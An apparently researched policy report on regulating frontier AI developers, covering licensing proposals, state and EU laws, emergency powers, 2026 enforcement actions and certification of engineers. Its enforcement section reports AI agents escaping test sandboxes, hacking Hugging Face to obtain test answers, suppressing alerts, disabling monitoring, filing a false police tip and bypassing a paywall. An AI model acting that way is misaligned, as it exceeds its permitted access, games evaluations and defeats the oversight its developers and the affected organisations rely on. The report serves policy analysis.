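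Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous developers below the threshold. A separate set of rules for firms might cover them if there were only a few. If there were many, governments might consider strict limits on who could possess or use powerful models. Such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing in defences for critical infrastructure.

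Smaller developers could catch up quickly. If the cost of matching a model fell as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls, a $1 billion model would cost about $167 million to match a year later. A licence required only of the biggest spenders could control who first reaches a dangerous capability. That would give everyone else some time to prepare, but it would not stop smaller developers from reaching the same capability later.

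### State and European duties

California's SB 53 has triggers of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and it lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado traces how other states adopted California's definition. New York's original law also had a test based on the cost of computing and covered smaller models that learn from a larger model's answers, but amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's threshold.

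The three state laws differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Starting in 2027, it also requires the registration statement. But all three states let developers write their own safety frameworks.

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the provider of each model, usually the developer. A model above the Act's compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Unless the provider rebuts that presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, it must test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, that would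 be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

Like California's law, the other laws require developers to disclose or manage risks, but not to get approval before training. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which resembles suspending a licence, but it does not decide in advance who may develop a model.

These thresholds may soon cover far more models than legislators intended. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when the United States first used that figure in 2023. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Commission can itself change the European threshold. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write a definition based on capabilities and update it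 regularly. Such a definition would track how dangerous a model is more closely than a compute threshold does, but it would have to avoid rewarding developers who did not test.

### The federal proposals

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The table compares the main proposals for frontier developers.

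| Proposal | Approval in advance? | Who tests or checks | Who can stop work | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No, but large developers must register | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest firms | Commerce Secretary | Most duties start a year after enactment |
| SAFE AI Act | No general licence | Outside reviewers | The government, in an emergency | Still a draft |
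| MONITOR Act | Yes, for each model before release | A testing regime set by a new regulator | The new regulator | Introduced in December 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Leaked in October 2026 |
| Amodei's plan | No general licence | Outside testers and evaluators inside the firm | The government, for risky training | An outline for legislation |

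Among the bills it covers, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval for each advanced model before releasing it, so the Act would license models rather than firms. An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

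The SAFE AI Act is less developed, and in November its sponsors were still asking for comments before writing the final text. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill that would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The bill would let states set stricter rules.

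Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan the same month in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside developer firms and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

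### Three levels of duty in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. As introduced, the bill has three levels of duty. One level applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report when they release the model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

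A developer is "large" if, with its affiliates, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the department. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These developers must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate.

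These verifiers need a government licence, although the developers they check do not. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier broke its own testing plan, lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be too dangerous. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The main risk for a careless verifier would therefore be losing its licence, which might happen only after the harm.

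The revenue test leaves a wide gap. A company that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use would not count as large if neither it nor its affiliates had any revenue, so it would not need to register, write a safety framework or hire an auditor. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover that company because it depends only on spending. An earlier draft had a wider gap because a company needed $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

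The compute test could also become a problem. The July text lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though most of Anthropic's 2026 models were already below the compute threshold. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above that threshold, but its safety framework would have to cover only the models above it. The bill otherwise regulates firms, but this rule has the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about.

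Registration, safety frameworks and annual audits would begin a year after enactment. Verification of the largest developers would begin a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to do the work, which could be much later if nobody qualified. The emergency powers have no such delay.

The July text would also have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its limits on state laws made it harmful overall. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws and is less prescriptive than the SAFE and MONITOR proposals.

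### Who has to go to court

Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary can suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one that could, through certain means such as a cyberattack, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.

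A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. During that time the developer can ask the department for a hearing, but a court can review the order only on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The maximum fine for disobeying is $10 million a day, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spends daily on compute and infrastructure. The threat of up to ten years in prison would probably matter more to the person giving the instructions.

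Anthropic's leaked draft does almost the opposite. The department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would not defer to the department's judgement (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Hashim criticises the draft but praises its provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's limits on state laws.

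*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a compromise in which the government could stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. If they did, the order would stay in force for a limited time while the court decided. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm.

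ARI's version seems the most sensible for emergencies, since a developer can usually recover from a delay of a few days but can't recall published weights. A 45-day delay with hardly any access to a court is harder to justify, because judges can hear urgent cases much sooner.

### What a full licence would add

A full licence would make the developer show in advance that it could handle the work, whereas emergency powers let the government act once it has found a serious danger. Before training a model above a set scale, the developer would submit its plans for security and testing and name the executives responsible for each. Existing developers would need temporary licences while the regulator reviewed their applications, because otherwise the law would shut them all down the day it took effect.

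The licence could require the developer to protect both its weights and its training methods, and to get evidence that the owner of any rented data centre was protecting them too. It could require safety tests before employees used a new model for important work, not only before customers did. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that ordinary product rules miss this stage and the pressure on developers to rush when they are losing a race. The developer might also need permission for a training run several times larger than its last. Amodei's waiting period could easily be another condition.

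Inspectors would work at the developer's offices, as they do at nuclear plants. They would read test results, compare them with computing records and choose for themselves which staff to interview. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports independent monitors inside AI companies, and ARI wants a permanent team like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. Ten inspectors at each of ten developers would cost $50 million a year, assuming $500,000 a person. Each developer's share would be $5 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in an hour.

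The regulator could respond to a breach without closing the company. It could delay the next large training run, much as the FAA limited Boeing's production. It might also restrict the company's internal use of one model while letting customers keep using older models that had caused no trouble.

A regulator that licensed developers would still need to check individual models, because a careful developer can produce a dangerous one. But if models needed approval only before release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, a developer could already have been using them internally for months. Aviation regulators approve both an aircraft's design and the company that builds it, and a frontier AI regulator might reasonably approve both the model and its developer.

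### Would a licence protect the largest firms?

Licences can keep out competitors. If complying cost $50 million a year, mostly for security, it would take 5 per cent of a $1 billion budget but about 0.1 per cent of a $40 billion one. Licensing delays would also hurt a newcomer waiting to sell its first model more than an established firm with other products. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

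The usual way to spare start-ups the burden of a licence is to exempt small firms. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office that tying the Act's duties to research spending would do this. He is largely right, since a company that has spent $10 billion in three years can afford a verifier. But a firm just below a spending threshold might limit its research to avoid the next set of duties, so it would be better to increase the duties gradually than in one large jump.

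Exemptions don't help if the established firms write the standards. A regulator might copy the security methods of the five largest developers and require a newcomer to build the same expensive systems, even if the newcomer had found a cheaper way to protect its weights. ARI would let developers contribute evidence but leave the decision to the government. The law could also specify the result developers must achieve instead of the method, and forbid any limit on the number of licences.

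### Political abuse

A government that can refuse a licence could use that power to punish a company for annoying it. Officials wouldn't need to refuse openly, because asking for more documents each month could have the same effect. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the company's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch".

However, leaving the law as it is doesn't remove this danger. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach, and they report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A statute could at least require officials to publish their criteria and explain their decisions.

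The July text of the FRONTIER Act also tries to restrain the president. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still claim a different reason, so the protection would depend partly on whether courts examined if that reason was the real one.

A full licence would need more safeguards, because the regulator would make many routine decisions. The regulator could have a deadline for ruling on each application, after which the developer could ask a court to order a decision. Congress could also give licensing power to a commission with members from both parties, as it did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in 2025 without giving a cause, so this safeguard may be weaker than it looks.

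### Can a regulator judge the work?

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the main requirements in a blueprint for federal AI rules, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. If nobody knows which tests show that a model is safe, a licence could give the public false confidence.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers. Steady demand for verification would bring money and talent to a field that depends on a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research. But verifiers may also become more lenient to attract customers. Bullock predicted that Anthropic's draft, which sets no standards for evaluators, would produce "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

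ARI would start with government examiners and use private verifiers only once enough qualified ones existed. In the final phase, each type of risk would have two verifiers, and the government would assign one of them. The government would always do some examinations itself. ARI thinks the government can build the expertise it needs but may struggle with the volume of work.

A regulator can check whether a developer guards its weights, keeps its test records and tells the truth before the science of AI safety is complete. The first licence could focus on these duties, and the regulator could add tests as researchers develop them. The licence should not describe the developer's models as safe.

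### Developers abroad

An American licence could cover foreign developers that sell to American customers, just as the EU's law covers American firms that sell in Europe. The regulator could tell businesses not to buy from an unlicensed developer and tell data centre operators not to rent chips to it. This would seriously threaten a company that wanted American revenue or needed American-owned computing power.

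It would be much less of a threat to a developer that trained a model in its own country and published the weights. It would also do little about a foreign company that used a model only internally. If strict American rules slowed licensed developers, they might even help such companies catch up.

An American developer that moved abroad to avoid licensing would have to persuade thousands of skilled staff to follow, and it would still need a licence to sell to American customers. The greater risk is that it would keep its offices in California and do its riskiest training through a foreign subsidiary. The licence should therefore cover everything that the company and its affiliates do, anywhere. The definition of affiliates needs care. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines them as companies connected "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might leave out a subsidiary that the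 developer owned directly.

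## What enforcement against AI developers has achieved

American and European officials had no developer licence to suspend or revoke in 2026, so they relied on other measures, including consumer protection law, export controls and informal requests. The table shows how far each effort had got by early December. None had led to a publicly reported fine.

| Authority | Main action | Status |
|---|---|---|
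| California, under SB 53 | Collects developers' safety reports | No known court case |
| California, under older laws | Sued OpenAI on 16 November | Allegations that no court has yet decided |
| US Commerce Department | Restricted two Anthropic models on 12 June | Order lifted on 30 June |
| White House task force | Agreed deadlines with six companies | Voluntary, starting on 31 December |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI | Investigation under way |
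| European Commission | Questioned Anthropic and OpenAI | Formal investigations reportedly planned |

### How the agents got out

Much of this activity followed incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped their developers' test environments.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". It had been running an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated. The agent escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

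In a more detailed report on 26 August, OpenAI said that experimental models undergoing cybersecurity tests had bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to Hugging Face, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or its services.

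California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A duty to report incidents promptly does little good if the developer doesn't notice them.

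The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five developers, collects several other cases from news reports. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's model Claude allegedly sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall protecting vote-count data in Georgia. The cases vary widely in seriousness, and the list is not neutral, since it was compiled for a lawsuit.

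### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53, which makes developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, took effect in January 2026. State officials said the Hugging Face hack, the year's best-known incident, fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. According to the National Law Review, it includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception by a model that defeats its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. There were no reports of injuries from the hack. A threshold based on injury will exclude many of the near misses that a safety regulator would most want to study, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites plants even for faulty loudspeakers.

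Outsiders know little about the incidents that developers did report. The state's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries by 1 January 2027, but these won't name companies, so readers won't be able to compare a company's reports with its public statements. The safety frameworks are public, but they describe what a company has promised to do, and someone still has to check whether it kept those promises.

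About six weeks before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI case fits that prediction, since Bonta's investigation followed a public incident rather than a problem officials had found in a filing.

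*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful, describing SB 53 as a critical first step intended mainly to produce evidence for later policy. Developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check their claims. But a year after the law passed, the report still treats some basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Little verification therefore took place in the first year, and the report recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

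The Carnegie report's contributors also show how small this field is. Tino Cuéllar, who with Hadfield had proposed a national register of models, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and, with Ramakrishnan, wrote the case for regulating firms, is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. A licensing authority would have to hire from the same group.

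The hack had political effects. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026), but in August it said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

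### California's case against OpenAI

In September Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November under California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and he does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53.

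Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

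The investigation has already produced some information. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. But he also accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An inspector with a standing right to read test records, as nuclear inspectors have, would not have had to argue over each request.

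The suit asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be only $400,000. A court might instead count every misleading statement or every person misled, which could make the penalty far larger. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. The order to change its practices could matter most because it could work much like licence conditions, though a judge would set them after the harm and for only one developer.

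In a letter of 4 August, attorneys general from other states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). At least eight states had already sued the company over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. Florida's suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). The lawsuits concern a product already on sale, so they may do little to change how developers test unreleased models.

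The advocacy groups' lawsuit goes further than Bonta's by seeking a court order to halt development at all five companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). It is a private claim, so it is not evidence of what any regulator has concluded.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

More than a month before OpenAI disclosed the hack, the federal government had shown that it could stop a model. At that stage, it was mostly concerned about what people might do with the models. In April, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and by May the White House was preparing to act as a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

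President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. It directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models were "covered frontier models", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The order stated that the relevant section did not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models.

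Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The government cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. People later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

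This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), which also describes how the controls ended. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June, the department let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. The senators accepted that the concern may have been real but objected to the secrecy. They also warned that customers who couldn't rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the order. That is weak evidence, since the price could have risen for other reasons.

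OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned a wide release but agreed to the government's request to begin with a small group of partners. The administration cleared the model for wide release on 8 July, 12 days after the preview.

The June order also set a 1 August deadline for a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. A White House official said the government finished it on time. But the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen the details before officials briefed them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished when critics raised the issue later that month.

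### Licensing without a law

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The government sets standards that models must meet, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they can release a model. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose two products, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been justified. It objects that nobody outside the government can tell whether it was, and that a president could use the same power to favour a political ally or a company in which he had invested.

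The administration says the reviews are voluntary. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to encourage innovation, strengthen American cyber defences and protect technology from foreign adversaries. On this view, the export controls were a separate response to a specific threat, and OpenAI chose to cooperate.

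Settling the disagreement would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. If the Commerce Department would have blocked GPT-5.6, then OpenAI needed permission to release it, which is in effect a licence. Nobody knows whether it would have, because OpenAI didn't refuse, but the threat was credible two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

Even if the Center for American Progress is right, the government was controlling the release of particular models rather than deciding which firms were fit to develop them. Neither episode stopped a training run. The controls also lacked the protections that normally come with a licence, such as the published criteria and right of appeal that the senators asked for.

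Another worry is who does the testing. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer or a rival would have more reason to accept an unwelcome test result from an independent agency.

### Auditors by 31 December

After the escapes, the White House also turned to how developers monitor their own models. Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia on 29 September, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The six companies include the five developers with the most computing capacity. The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the SI Force, the government's task force on superintelligence, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national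 intelligence.

Each company is to set up an internal safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. It is to write standards for its internal controls and create an independent committee to review whether it is keeping to the accord by the end of January. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) both attribute their accounts of the plan to the White House.

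The deadlines have set dates, but Faisal notes that there is no penalty for missing them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". The parties also had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor but give that auditor very little to review.

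### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has no special authority over AI safety, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

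Testimony can be useful to the FTC because an executive under oath has to respond to follow-up questions, while a company's lawyers can write a careful answer to a request for documents. A demand for testimony does not mean that the FTC suspects the executive of breaking the law. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC had not announced any charges by early December.

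Deception inquiries may lead lawyers to advise developers to say less about safety, because a company that promises to contain its agents and fails is easier to pursue than one that promised nothing. SB 53 partly solves this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A licence could go further by specifying what developers must promise.

### Europe and the research exemption

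Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Opening a formal investigation would be only an early step toward deciding whether either company broke the law.

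The Commission may first have to show that the law applies. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exclusion covers the tests from which the agents escaped. It exists so that scientists can experiment without completing all the paperwork required for a commercial product.

One reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's servers are clearly in the real world. But in the Act that phrase refers to a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox. An accident of this kind may not fit either category well.

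The other reply, that all of the work was research before release, depends on which models took part. The state attorneys general's letter cites a Tom's Hardware article that names GPT-5.6 Sol along with unreleased models. The reply would be harder to defend for a model that was already on sale in Europe.

If the lawyers who favour the broad exemption are right, the European rules have a serious gap. A developer could do its most dangerous work before selling anything, and the Commission would gain authority only afterwards. Timing might also be disputed, because the Hugging Face hack happened in July and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, although the duties on developers of new models had applied for a year by then.

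### What changed developers' conduct

So far, fines can have had an effect only through the fear of future ones. The fastest result came from the export controls on Anthropic, which took two models offline within hours. This formal order probably made informal requests to other developers more persuasive. Together, the order and the requests gave the government a good deal of control over release dates. There is much less evidence that they made the models safer, because the government did not publish what it wanted fixed or whether Anthropic had fixed it.

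The clearest changes to safety practice came at OpenAI after the hack, when it said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. It had announced these steps by the end of August, before Bonta's formal investigation and well before his lawsuit, so neither can have prompted them. Publicity is a better explanation, but OpenAI also had a reason to act even if nobody else had found out, because the agents had compromised its own systems. Politicians were also paying attention, and within two days of the company's announcement, House members had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

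It isn't clear how well the repairs worked. According to Bonta, whose statement Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This could mean the new safeguards were weak, or that OpenAI was looking harder and telling the public more. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could find out which.

Publicity also depends on somebody noticing the incident. Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI, but a victim with weaker security might never have known. And it comes after the damage is done. The attorneys general criticised OpenAI for not confirming that its sandbox was sealed, but only after the agents had left it. A licence could have required that check before the test began.

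## Certifying individual machine learning engineers

A regulator could also place duties directly on the people who build and test frontier models. Calls to "certify AI engineers" can refer to at least four schemes, which cover different people and address different dangers.

### Four kinds of certificate

| Scheme | Who it would cover | What someone would check | What losing it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
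| Competence examination | Everyone who trains or modifies frontier models, probably thousands of people | Technical knowledge and knowledge of safety rules | A ban on that work at every employer |
| Security vetting | Anyone who can copy model weights or switch off monitoring, including contractors | Identity, criminal record, finances and foreign ties | Loss of access, and perhaps of the job |
| Required signature | Perhaps a few dozen senior engineers at each developer | Experience, and the evidence behind each approval | No power to approve, but other technical work is still allowed |
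| Accountable managers | Perhaps five to ten executives at each developer | Fitness for the post, and the steps they took to prevent breaches | Removal from that post |

An examination does little to screen out dishonest engineers. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He could presumably have passed a technical test. A background check when he was hired might have cleared him too, since the copying began about three years after he joined. Vetting therefore has to continue after hiring, as it does for staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens.

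Vetting can also exclude the wrong people. Many researchers at American developers are foreign nationals, and a rule based on citizenship instead of conduct would bar them all. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order briefly had a similar effect at Anthropic, where foreign employees lost access to two of the company's models.

A required signature would apply to decisions such as starting a large training run, letting staff use a new model or declaring a test environment sealed. The requirement helps only if the company can't ask someone else to sign when an engineer refuses. In January 1986, Allan McDonald refused to sign a recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. He was at the launch site as the senior representative of Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. A company vice-president signed instead, and the shuttle broke apart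 the next day, killing all seven people on board. An AI law could require a developer to report every refusal to the regulator before anyone else signed.

Accountable managers, as in British banking, need no technical licence, but they must take reasonable steps to make sure the work is done properly.

### Sharma's proposal

The most detailed case for licensing engineers is *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a law review article by Sharma (2025), a professor at Fordham Law School. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed it in a blog post, *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024). He had "mixed feelings" because he saw the appeal of licensing but doubted that it was feasible.

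One of Sharma's main examples is the rush to build AI tools for diagnosing covid. Developers produced hundreds within months, and a review of 62 found none fit for clinical use. Many had basic errors in their training or testing. Sharma blames engineers who didn't know how to build better systems or whose employers told them not to, and concludes that the law should regulate engineers before there is a product to inspect.

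Anyone building commercial AI products would need a licence. A federal board would decide which work required one. Sharma says training models must require a licence but leaves open whether compiling the data should. The board could create several grades of licence, much as nurse practitioners are now licensed to do some work once reserved for doctors.

Academic research and open-source projects would be exempt, on the grounds that a doctor studying new treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. But a frontier developer's experiments and internal models aren't for public use either, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. If the board read the exemption broadly, the certification requirement wouldn't cover some of the most dangerous work.

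The board and professional associations would write technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts developed over six years. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could order more training, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence. Sharma accepts that professions often protect their own members. To limit this, people who don't practise AI engineering could hold half of the board's seats, and an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards.

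### How malpractice would work

In an ordinary negligence case, a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although the industry had no custom of carrying them.

Malpractice law defers much more to custom. The court asks whether the professional followed accepted practice, and other experts testify about what that practice is. A professional who follows a respectable minority view is not liable. According to Sharma, courts would refuse to apply this standard to AI engineers unless AI engineering were a licensed profession.

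Certification would expose engineers to more liability but give them a better defence. Third parties harmed by an AI product could sue the engineer, who could not avoid this liability by contract. But an engineer who had followed professional standards would be well protected from a jury angry about the result. Employers would probably pay for insurance, so victims could recover more than the engineer owned. Engineers would also have to record their decisions, much as doctors keep notes, which would make it easier to trace where a project went wrong.

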